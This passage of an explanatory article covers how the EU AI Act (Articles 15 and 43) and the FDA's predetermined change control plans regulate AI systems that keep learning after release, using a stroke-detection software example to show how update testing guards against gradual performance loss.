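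The article requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interacting with people or other systems. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but the article doesn't require these plans in every system.

Developers of systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. A hiring system could create such a feedback loop if it learned only from the careers of people it had recommended, because it would have no data on whether it had wrongly rejected anyone. This rule does not specifically address catastrophic forgetting, but a system that lost an important skill might breach the requirement for consistent performance.

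These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as toys.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if its developer defined them in advance and included them in the original assessment.

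### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022, and the FDA completed its guidance for AI software two years later.

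A plan has three parts. For software that detects strokes on brain scans, they might look like this:

1. The description of modifications says that the manufacturer will retrain the software twice a year on images from new scanners.
2. The modification protocol explains how it will collect the images, retrain and test the software, and release the update. It might require the new version to find at least 92% of strokes in a separate set of scans.
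3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

If a retrained version finds only 90% of strokes, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Adding brain tumour detection would also fall outside the plan and normally require a new application.

If each version is allowed to find up to 1 percentage point fewer strokes than the last, ten updates could each pass and still lose 10 points in total. Testing each update against the original version or a fixed minimum, such as the 92% here, prevents this.

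Neither Article 15 of the AI Act nor the FDA's guidance sets a maximum failure rate for months of unattended work or a minimum length for trials, so compliance doesn't establish that a system can run for a month without supervision. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and stop a high-risk system while it is in use. Testing on separate scans is reasonable for a stroke detector, because it examines each patient afresh. If an agent carries notes and unfinished payments from one week to the next, short separate tests would miss the errors that build up over those weeks.
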